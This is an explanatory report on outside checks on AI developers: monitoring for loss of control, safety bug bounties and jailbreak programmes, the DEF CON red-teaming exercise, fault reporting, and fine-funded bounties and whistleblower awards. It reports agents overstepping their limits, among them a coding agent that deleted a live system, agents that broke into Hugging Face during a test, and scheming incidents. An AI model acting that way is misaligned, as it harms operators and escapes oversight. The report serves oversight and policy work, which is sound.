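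Customers cannot check the models that a company uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, so no customer could have demanded a proof.

Certificate Transparency has two advantages that a similar log for AI would lack. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one immediately, while experts may argue for months about whether a safety test was any good. Browsers also enforce the rules automatically, so users don't need to know about them. No equivalent software blocks an AI model whose test results are missing from a log. Governments could require logged results for the models they buy, and cloud companies could require them for the models they host, but some of the largest cloud companies are also AI developers.

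### Looking for loss of control in public evidence

Some failures appear only after release. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. People might not have foreseen this even with an accurate record of the agent's earlier test scores.

Bollinger and colleagues, who recount this case, proposed in June 2026 that an international body watch for loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction. The body would rely mainly on evidence that outsiders can collect without a developer's permission. The proposal, based partly on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and investigations, identifies 12 kinds of evidence.

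Conversations that users post online are among the easiest to collect. The Loss of Control Observatory examined more than 183,000 of them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. This kind of monitoring can find cases worth investigating, but it is less reliable as a measure of how often AI systems scheme, because people are more likely to post a conversation if something strange happened in it.

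Certificate logs could also help investigators detect an AI agent that had copied itself to a rented server. If the agent set up a secure website there, it would normally need a certificate, and the site's name would appear in the logs. Investigators could compare the entry with public records of internet addresses and hosting companies. But a certificate doesn't show whether a person or an AI system requested it, and Cloudflare had trouble spotting false certificates even for its own address. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting this kind of copying as low without a regulator's access to private data and high with it.

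The body would also study public code, government purchasing records, company filings and incident databases, which are easy to obtain but less revealing. The interviewees had more confidence in oddities in an AI system's work, such as doing far more than the task required or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

To prevent capture, Bollinger and colleagues want the body to have a federated structure and to be independent of developers and of any single country. They think steady funding from outside the industry is the most valuable reform, and that philanthropists could pay to start the work now.

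A developer could not end this body's work by withdrawing an invitation, the way it could end METR's. Other companies could still obstruct it, because much of the evidence is on social media and code-sharing sites whose owners can restrict access, as Meta did when it closed CrowdTangle. Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would act as intermediaries for private evidence, but they mostly depend on developers' consent themselves.

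Bollinger and colleagues admit that much of the best evidence is in private logs they cannot reach. An agent that runs entirely on somebody's own computer leaves few traces elsewhere. Researchers cannot use public evidence to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested the proposed methods on a confirmed case, because there has not been one.

The proposal is too optimistic about the lead its interviewees considered best, network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of these companies whenever it needs to reason. Bollinger and colleagues say at one point that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but they rate monitoring it as only moderately feasible and acknowledge that the cloud companies are the ones who can see it. In practice, a monitoring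 body would need the companies' cooperation or a law requiring them to share the data.

Attestations could make the public evidence more reliable. Today anyone can fake a conversation with an AI system, and a developer can dismiss a real one as fake. Under Schnabl and colleagues' design, a user who posted a worrying reply could also post the attestation that came with it, and anyone could check which model produced the reply. This would require developers to run their ordinary services inside enclaves, and they have little reason to pay for a system that makes complaints about their models easier to prove.

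## Bounties for finding faults in AI systems

Several AI developers run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report faults in their models. Such a programme should be hard to capture, because a company cannot befriend, hire or intimidate everyone who might send in a report. But the developer usually decides what counts as a fault, who may look for one, how much to pay for it and whether anyone else hears about it.

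### How a bounty programme works

The organiser first sets the scope, meaning the products people may test and the kinds of fault that earn money. It then decides whether anybody may take part or only approved applicants. Someone who finds a fault sends a report with the steps to reproduce it. The organiser's staff repeat the steps, judge how serious the fault is, and pay according to a scale. Disclosure rules determine whether and when the finder may publish the fault, which is often only after the company has had time to repair it.

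Companies often use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle the reports and payments, but the company still makes the important decisions.

This arrangement suits ordinary security faults well. OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 such faults between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that since November exceptional findings have been eligible for $100,000, plus bonuses for a good report and past contributions.

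Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to cover with a bounty programme than security flaws. OpenAI excluded them from the security programme it started in 2023 because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a model that gives dangerous advice may need more training or a new filter, and even then it may give the same advice when the question is worded differently.

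### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions on their own. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways of getting around its account bans, which mostly harm OpenAI. OpenAI's own teams sort the reports. The company sets rewards at its discretion, up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

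OpenAI can pay about 23 times as much for a security fault as for a safety fault. Part of the gap may reflect how much a security fault would be worth to criminals and how quickly engineers can act on it. But it also gives skilled testers who want to earn money a reason to look for security faults instead of safety faults.

The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI pays for some of these in private programmes on biological weapons. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten test questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the reward, cut the questions to five and limited the test to the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000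 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Applicants must still give their affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. People apply through HackerOne, and accepted applicants get free use of a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with the current safeguards in place. Anthropic grades the answers on an internal scale and pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion".

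Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they take part. They may not disclose the questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak without permission, even if Anthropic has already fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

| Programme | Top reward | Entry | Confidentiality | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Public | No non-disclosure agreement in the announcement | Number of rewards and average payment |
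| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | By application | Non-disclosure agreement | None in its announcements |
| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | By application | Non-disclosure agreement, covering even repaired faults | Participation and outcomes of two earlier rounds |

Anthropic first tested a new set of filters with 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000, according to Willison. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that it drew 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

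The two rounds show that a private round with no winners is weak evidence that nobody can break a safeguard. They do not prove that open entry finds more faults, because they tested different versions of the filters.

### Complaints about the programmes, and the companies' reasons

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the companies' programmes are too narrow. One programme it criticises is the original GPT-5.5 biology bounty, which offered $25,000 for a jailbreak of a single product and required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July changes address the complaints about the reward and the short duration, but not those about entry and secrecy.

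The essay also objects that OpenAI publishes no record of which safety reports it has accepted or rejected, or why. When the essay was written, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was rejecting good reports to save money. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it only in March 2026, so the six rewards may reflect a few months' work rather than a year's.

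The companies have reasons for their limits. Anthropic explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it admitted only invited researchers so that it could respond quickly to their submissions. OpenAI's programme rules, which the essay quotes, describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Both companies also have an obvious reason to vet people who will try to extract instructions for biological weapons, and to stop them from publishing whatever works. OpenAI gave no reason for limiting the GPT-5.5 test to one product, though a fixed target makes attempts easier to compare.

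These are good reasons for restricting entry and keeping working jailbreaks secret, but they don't justify hiding how many reports a company rejected and why. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of rejected reports by type of fault, with a sentence explaining each kind of rejection, without giving attackers anything useful. Outsiders could then begin to tell whether a company pays few bounties because its system is robust or because it judges reports too strictly.

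The agreements can also reduce what the public learns about faults. People already look for jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report from the think tank Rethink Priorities, warns that a private bounty may pay such people to send a company examples that they would otherwise have made public. The company might fix the fault sooner, but policymakers and rival developers would not learn about it, and the developer would have more control over what the public knows than it had before the programme.

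### A disputed jailbreak: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 two of Anthropic's models were off the market for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The American government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

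Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Several weaker models it tested, including one from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

This is Anthropic's account, and it may leave out concerns the government had. Even so, the case shows that the response to a report depends heavily on who judges its severity. If the researchers had sent the same report to a private bounty programme, the company could have classed it as minor, paid little or nothing, and kept it secret.

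Anthropic has since drafted a public scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a HackerOne channel for reports about Fable 5. Anthropic says the scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Judges may raise the resulting score but not lower it. This helps stop a company from playing down a fault, although the company may still do the initial scoring.

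A jailbreak scores zero on the last of the four criteria if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, and Anthropic presents the scale as a guide to its response, not as a way to set rewards. A company that did use the scale to set rewards would pay less to reporters who kept quiet at its request.

### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, ran one of the most open tests of bounties for AI faults. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for faults in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

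The organisers deliberately made ambitious claims in OLMo's model card, such as that the model could support all common uses of a language model. Participants won prizes by showing that OLMo systematically fell short of the card. The judges assessed whether each fault was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation.

This rule gave outsiders a definite standard for judging the developer. One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the card seemed to allow legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges changed the card to say that the model was unsuitable for this use. Such a change takes little effort and does not improve the model, but the warning was useful because lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that other AI systems had made up.

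Most participants tried to get past the safeguards instead. A security engineer began by submitting single prompts that produced harmful answers. The judges rejected these at first, because any language model will sometimes fail and one failure does not show a pattern. They then introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples alongside the $500 prize for systematic faults. Participants submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped accepting them for the smaller prize at the end of the first day. The engineer was frustrated by both refusals but learned to build a stronger case, and won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

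McGregor and colleagues draw practical lessons from this. Organisers should publish examples of good reports, offer small rewards for promising leads but limit them, and give participants a way to classify large numbers of answers. Developers need to state what a model is for, because nobody can show that it has failed at an unstated purpose. The judging panel also needs varied expertise. At DEF CON, for example, the panel had to decide whether a chemical formula described something dangerous, and whether material that is taboo in one culture and normal in another counted as harmful.

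The developer had less control here than in the programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone at the conference could enter, the event was public, and the software recorded every prompt and answer, so disputes could be checked against the record. Volunteer ombudspeople helped participants argue their case. But the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, and they changed the rules halfway through. They seem to have done so in good faith, and McGregor and colleagues, some of whom were judges, are frank about the problems. A developer that wanted to avoid paying could change the rules in the same way to disqualify the faults people were finding.

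### Who should set the criteria

Rethink Priorities considers who runs a bounty programme and sets its criteria to be one of the most important design choices. It prefers to give both jobs to an outside body, such as an evaluator or a government, rather than to the developer. That body publishes a list of dangerous things that a model should not be able to do. It then pays anyone who gets a publicly available model to do one of them, and by default publishes the reports that are safe to release.

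The prizes could reach $1 million, since the criteria would be narrow and few people would meet them. Rethink Priorities estimated that a trial would take about four months of staff time and cost $500,000. It also proposed a cheaper version, in which a developer's panel awards up to $10,000 for whatever it finds useful and prizes total about $50,000.

Precise outside criteria let participants tell in advance what will win, which attracts more skilled people, according to organisers of other AI prizes. The criteria also stop a developer from avoiding payment by deciding afterwards that a fault was not serious. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest for ChatGPT had vaguer criteria and an internal panel. It drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credit for OpenAI's services, and one researcher thought none had taught OpenAI anything valuable. As of 2023, OpenAI had not released the entries.

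A bounty with fixed criteria finds only the faults its organisers thought to list. Nobody at DEF CON had listed legal advice as a danger. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, suggested a compromise to Rethink Priorities in which participants propose a kind of fault they think they can demonstrate, and the organiser agrees a prize before they start. Participants then know how much they will earn if they succeed, and the organiser does not need to foresee every fault.

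Rethink Priorities expected funding for an outside organiser to come from philanthropists or governments, while other proposals would pay testers from fines or in digital tokens. A company can also run the contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. Such a firm is independent of any one developer's judges, but if it also sold its services to developers, it would have much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor with few clients.

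Even a well-funded organiser depends on the developers, because someone trying to make a model misbehave is probably breaking its terms of use, and the developer could close their account. Rethink Priorities therefore advises organisers to seek the developer's cooperation first, and to go ahead without it only if the developer refuses for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

### Safe harbour and a shared reporting system

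A safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, would reduce this dependence. In 2024 OpenAI promised one for research on faults in its models, if researchers followed its policy. This helps, but OpenAI can change the policy. At an October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI helped to organise, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover tests of software security. He wanted lawmakers to extend them explicitly to research on bias, harmful answers and other faults that don't involve breaking into a computer.

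In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and a large group of colleagues proposed combining safe harbour with a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre to pass the reports to everyone affected. They count a model's harmful behaviour as a flaw, as well as security holes. The proposal builds on coordinated disclosure, the practice in software security of telling those who can fix a fault before telling the public. AI also needs the shared centre because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that he had no standard procedure for AI faults and that it was often unclear whom to tell.

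*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free standard form for reporting faults in AI systems. The form has six required fields, and the team built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper also compares 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of these systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know that the systems existed.

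1. The reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The last kind of report goes no further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and the reporter gets advice on which authorities to contact.
2. The form then asks only for details relevant to that kind of flaw, such as the version of the model and how the reporter reached it.
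3. The software turns the answers into a report that other computers can read. The reporter can download it and stop there.
4. Otherwise, the software suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should know about the flaw. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends the report to all of them at once.

Sending a fault report to several recipients is a useful protection against capture, because a developer can't hide a report that has also gone to a public database and three competitors. It does less than a full disclosure centre would, since no staff check that anyone acts on the report. Established bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University could do this checking, and Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to use them more.

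Adoption has been partial. By June 2026 the form was available as an early demonstration, and several of the organisations that advised on it had committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues had tried the form with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Safe harbour seems to have made the least progress. Longpre and colleagues still call it essential and say that better reporting tools do not settle whether a researcher is legally at risk.

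The private bounties also make it harder to share flaws with other developers. Participants who sign Anthropic's agreement need the company's consent to send a jailbreak to anyone else, even if they suspect it also works on a competitor's model. Anthropic and OpenAI could solve this by adding a clause that lets participants report a flaw confidentially to any other developer it affects.

### Floods of weak reports

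An open offer of money attracts many poor reports. The DEF CON judges compared each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper in need of peer review, and they sent most back at the first stage. Fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a cash prize, according to Rethink Priorities. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more reports than the 495 hackers at DEF CON produced in two days.

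Bugcrowd's usual remedy is to rank participants by their record and give the better ones access to more programmes. McGregor and colleagues think this would have saved them a great deal of work. But ranking favours people who already know how to write a good report. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests giving newcomers a practice version of the system where they could prove themselves, perhaps with an AI model grading their attempts. An AI grader would be cheap, but a developer that supplied it would control one more step in the bounty process.

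Another way to cut the number is to require that a fault be easy to repeat. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks somebody's agent to work at least 50% of the time, which the essay considers far too strict. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail this test, but if it reached the agents of 1,000 users, it would hijack about 50 of them. The essay also notes that OpenAI's detailed rules accept less reliable attacks if the effect is serious and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke.

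An organiser would do better to ask for a measured failure rate and multiply it by the likely harm. A researcher who recorded 10 failures in 200 attempts would have good evidence of a fault even though the rate was only 5%. The DEF CON software logged both the attempts that worked and those that didn't, and an organiser could use similar logs to check such a claim without repeating the whole test.

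Weak reports are therefore mainly a problem of staffing and design. They are a much better reason to make a programme slow or selective than to make it secret.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

The objection to publication is stronger, because a universal jailbreak for biological questions could help somebody make a weapon and, unlike a typical software bug, may have no complete fix. Software researchers can often publish once a patch is out, but the finder of a jailbreak cannot be sure that a new filter blocks every variation, or that other developers have blocked any. This is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's rule that participants must keep quiet even about faults it has fixed.

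Alex Rice of HackerOne argued to Rethink Priorities that well-resourced criminals will probably find a dangerous fault anyway, so it is better for well-meaning people to find it first. That supports paying people to look for faults, but it doesn't show that they should publish the method.

Rethink Priorities wants organisers to publish reports by default and to explain publicly when they think one is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI did something similar in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which described harmful prompts and answers but left out some details. For the most dangerous subjects, a public record could give the date, the model, the type of harm, the severity score and whether the developer had fixed the fault, but leave out the prompt and the answer. Readers would know that a safeguard had failed, which matters for policy, without learning how to make it fail again.

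Someone must decide what to leave out, and the developer has an interest in leaving out too much. An outside body with suitable security could review those decisions. A central store of unrepaired faults would be an attractive target for thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep copies of the reports it sends.

### Faults that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can find serious security faults at AI companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. But most bounty hunters can only type into a product and read its responses. They could not have seen OpenAI's agents preparing to break into Hugging Face during an internal test, and they would have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

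Participants may be unable to see what causes even an ordinary fault. While reading the DEF CON reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter had been set up more permissively than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants had seen the effects but had no access to the settings. Anthropic's bounty participants test the filters that protect its live models, so their results should at least apply to what customers use, but they learn nothing about models that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

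Rethink Priorities' third design would give more access to a small group of about 20 people. They would pass background checks, sign non-disclosure agreements and spend a week testing a private system, perhaps with tools for retraining the model or examining its internal activity. Each could win up to $100,000, and the exercise would cost about $260,000 in total. The Pentagon has run a similar programme for its own computers.

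This would find faults that no public contest could, but it would lose most of what makes bounties hard to capture. The developer would control access and future invitations, as it does with METR, and these testers would also take prize money.

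## Rewards paid from fines: fine-insured bounties and whistleblower awards

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which faults earn a bounty and how much to pay. A fine-insured bounty would take both decisions away from the developer. Legislators would set a fine for some dangerous conduct, and anyone who proved in court that a developer broke the rule would get a reward out of the fine. Developers would carry insurance to cover the fines. The full scheme is only a proposal, but American agencies have paid whistleblowers a share of fines for years.

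### Robin Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson set out the scheme for ordinary crime in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that police officers protect one another and can quietly ignore offences by the mayor's friends. He wanted competing bounty hunters to enforce the law instead, including against each other.

1. The government sets a fine and a smaller bounty for each crime.
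2. Everyone must carry insurance that would cover at least a few million dollars in fines. Going without insurance is the one offence that needs some other official punishment.
3. A bounty hunter gathers evidence at its own expense and takes the case to court.
4. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine and the hunter collects the bounty. Otherwise the hunter gets nothing.

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019), Hanson proposes setting the fine by dividing the harm done by one more crime by the chance of catching it, then allowing for the cost of enforcement. If a violation does $10 million of harm and hunters catch one in four, the fine should be at least $40 million, so that offenders pay for the full harm on average.

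Insurers would have a reason to watch their clients. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook*, from a website that promotes the scheme, gives the example of a $1,000 fine for littering. An insurer that charges $10 a year for cover loses money if more than 1% of its customers litter, so it will try to find out which of them are likely to.

The idea of paying enforcers from fines is older. For centuries, English authorities paid bounties for convictions and split some fines with whoever enforced the law. In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler, whose theory of regulation started the modern study of capture, proposed letting enforcers keep the fines they collect, according to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*. An enforcer who will keep a $50,000 fine has no reason to take a smaller bribe.

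### Fines for building dangerous AI

Extinction Bounties proposes applying the scheme only to technologies that might end civilisation, such as frontier AI and engineered viruses. It argues that Hanson's full system is too strong for everyday offences, where people want some discretion and occasional warnings. It leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, since it predicts that anyone at risk would buy some. It proposes jail for offenders who cannot pay.

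The scheme would spread enforcement from one regulator to a developer's engineers, suppliers, rivals and insurers. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 40% if ten people know and 92% if fifty know. These figures are too high because real colleagues are less independent, since they own shares in the same company and may all believe in the project. Even so, a developer would find it much harder to keep a secret among fifty people than among five.

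Insurers could demand logs and inspections, raise premiums, or refuse to cover a developer, which would help bounty hunters decide which developers to investigate. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* cites aviation, where insurers routinely refuse to cover airlines that fall short on maintenance and training.

AI insurers have much less experience to draw on. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risks. Fine-insured bounties have one advantage here over compulsory liability insurance, because legislators set the fine and can keep it within what insurers are able to pay. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* gives up this advantage by suggesting that a fine equal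 to all the money in the world might be lenient.

### The $15 million offer

In Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a bounty hunter discovers a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine would be $50 million, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. The laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. Accepting would earn the hunter $5 million more than reporting, save the laboratory $35 million, and let the training continue. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off.

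A larger bounty shrinks that range. A hunter who stood to receive $49 million would have no reason to accept the $15 million offer, and the laboratory could gain at most $1 million by bribing the hunter. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* puts the payout at close to 100% of the fine, although the hunter in the collusion example gets only 20%.

Having more hunters also makes it harder for the laboratory to buy their silence. If several have proof, the laboratory must pay all of them, since any one could report it. At $15 million each, buying off three hunters would cost $45 million and buying off four would cost $60 million, which is more than the fine. Even if each settled for just over $10 million, buying off five would cost more than the fine.

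The mere possibility of another hunter is a weaker deterrent. If the laboratory pays one hunter $15 million and there is a probability *p* that somebody else proves the violation anyway, its expected cost is 15 + 50*p* million dollars, which is less than $50 million whenever *p* is below 70%. Hanson points out that the hunter could also come back for more money, or could be bluffing and recording the conversation as evidence.

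Insurance makes this problem worse, because once a client has broken the rule, its insurer has the money and the motive to buy silence. A short story in *The Forward* illustrates this, apparently unintentionally. An insurer buys documents showing that a company has cut corners on containing pollution, uses them to set an employee's premium, and does not make them public. After the company fails, people from the insurer are rumoured to have secretly sold the evidence to the company's founder at a large profit.

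Hanson would ban such deals, and most contact between hunters and insurers, where the fine is much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large. In the laboratory's case it is five times as large. Under the ban, however, a hunter who saw a violation coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning and might wait for it to happen. In *Designing Crime Bounties*, he also considers giving one hunter a temporary exclusive right to each case and auctioning the right again if the hunter brings no prosecution. Another option is to favour hunters with a record of recovering large fines, since taking hush money would damage that record.

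### Why the hunter should not get the whole fine

Paying out nearly the whole fine would prevent most bribes, but Hanson has good reason not to do it, because hunters would keep joining the hunt until their combined spending roughly equalled the bounty. Enforcing the rule could then cost society nearly as much as the fine.

A simpler problem is that an offender can ask a friend to report the offence. In the littering example, the whole $1,000 fine goes to the first person to report it, and a resident can pay $5 a year for a policy that covers 90% of a first fine. She could drop a sweet wrapper, have a friend report her, and pay $100 of the fine while the friend collected $1,000. Together they would make $895. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* describes paying a bounty to yourself as a feature, because it encourages members of a criminal group to turn each other in. In Hanson's version, nobody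 gets a bounty if offenders quickly turn themselves in, but a court might not discover that the person reporting was a friend.

The laboratory could try the same trick. If its insurer covered 90% of the $50 million fine, the laboratory would pay $5 million while its accomplice collected $10 million. The trick stops being profitable only if the laboratory's own share of the fine exceeds the bounty, which here means more than a fifth of the fine. With a bounty of $49 million, the laboratory would have to pay almost the entire fine, so the insurance would be nearly useless. A conviction might also end the project, so a laboratory would have more to lose from this trick than a litterer. Still, a moderate bounty combined with a ban on hush money looks safer than the near-total payout that Extinction Bounties proposes.

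### False accusations and lawful research

*The Catches* answers the worry about false accusations by noting that hunters get paid only if the court convicts. This discourages hopeless cases, but not long shots. If a case costs $200,000 to bring and the bounty is $10 million, a hunter should expect to profit whenever the chance of winning exceeds 2%. Hanson would make hunters liable for harm they cause and suggests that the losing side might pay court costs. If a losing hunter also owed $2 million for the defence, that threshold would rise to about 18%.

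Insurance would protect an honest engineer from ruin, but the engineer's premium would rise with the number of accusations, including false ones, against people in similar jobs.

The effect on lawful research is a stronger objection. *The Catches* admits that huge fines and poorly defined violations could scare people away from useful work, including work on AI safety. Yet *The Goal* suggests that the definition of a violation should probably "be left a little fuzzy". It would allow existing models but says that training more powerful ones probably deserves a fine. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a 2023 LessWrong essay that imagines a $1,000 fine in Arkansas for advancing AI, counts the chilling effect as one of the scheme's attractions.

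That makes sense for someone who wants to stop all work on stronger AI. But combining vague offences with a profit motive would work badly for a government that wants development to continue under safety rules, because hunters would test every ambiguity in court. Legislators could avoid most of this with a narrower rule, such as fining developers that knowingly publish false test results or hide records from their auditors.

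These rules would apply only where a government had adopted them. Extinction Bounties acknowledges that unsafe projects might move to other countries and expresses hope for an international agreement.

### Who would influence the court?

If any employee or competitor could sue, a developer could not protect itself by winning over one regulator. It would do better to influence the judges, because Hanson's scheme leaves little discretion to anyone else. One reader of his post objected that judges and prosecutors have often excused offenders who resembled them or shared their politics, and that a profit motive multiplies any injustice already in a legal system.

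Hanson's general answer to corruption is competition, since hunters could also earn bounties by exposing officials' crimes. That would help against a judge who took bribes, though another judge would have to hear the case. It would do little about a judge who sincerely trusted the industry. Extinction Bounties would rely on each country's existing courts, which at least avoids creating a special court that developers could help design. Those courts would need expert witnesses to explain whether a training run broke the rule, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers or hope to. Random assignment of judges, public hearings and appeals would reduce the risk of capture, but the scheme would do little for a country whose courts were already captured.

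### The SEC's whistleblower awards

Outsiders would struggle to prove what happened inside an AI company, so the most likely bounty hunters are its own employees. The best evidence on how insiders respond to rewards comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million.

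*The Gist* reports that the SEC has paid almost $2 billion in whistleblower awards to nearly 400 people since 2011. These payments are evidence that insiders can supply information investigators need. They are weaker evidence for the essay's conclusion that even the best-hidden conspiracies "reliably spring leaks", because they leave out conspiracies that never leaked. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a group of whistleblowers whose help widened an investigation and added to the charges. They shared about $12 million, and some had suffered hardship for reporting.

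A few people get much of the money. The largest award, $279 million in 2023, equals about 14% of the total given in *The Gist*. It went to someone whose tip helped expose bribery at the telecoms company Ericsson, and it came about four years after Ericsson's original settlement. An employee deciding whether to risk their career therefore faces a long wait for a very uncertain sum.

Weak claims add to the delay. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The SEC barred five people from the programme that year and warned that frivolous claims slow the review of good ones. Paying only for successful tips evidently does not stop people from sending weak ones that take almost no effort.

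In another 2025 case, a whistleblower saved the SEC's staff significant time and qualified for an award, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the offender. Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem.

The total also varies greatly from year to year. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its report for that year, but just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A single huge case can swing the total, so the fall does not prove the SEC has turned against whistleblowers.

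Whistleblowers still depend on the SEC, because they normally get nothing if it decides not to bring a case. A company with enough influence over the agency could therefore escape, even though the programme spreads detection among many people. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, goes further by letting private individuals sue on the government's behalf. Under that law Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, received about $266 million from a $900 million settlement in 2022, after spending seven years documenting payments to doctors.

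The Justice Department began a similar programme for antitrust crimes in July 2025, offering up to 30% of the fine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Bounty Hunting* (2025). It made its first award in January 2026, paying $1 million from a fine of $3.28 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Awards $1 Million in First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Payment*.

### Whistleblower law for AI

An employee who reports a dangerous AI model could claim an SEC award only if the company had also broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about the danger. The main proposals for AI whistleblowers focus on protecting them from retaliation and do not include payment.

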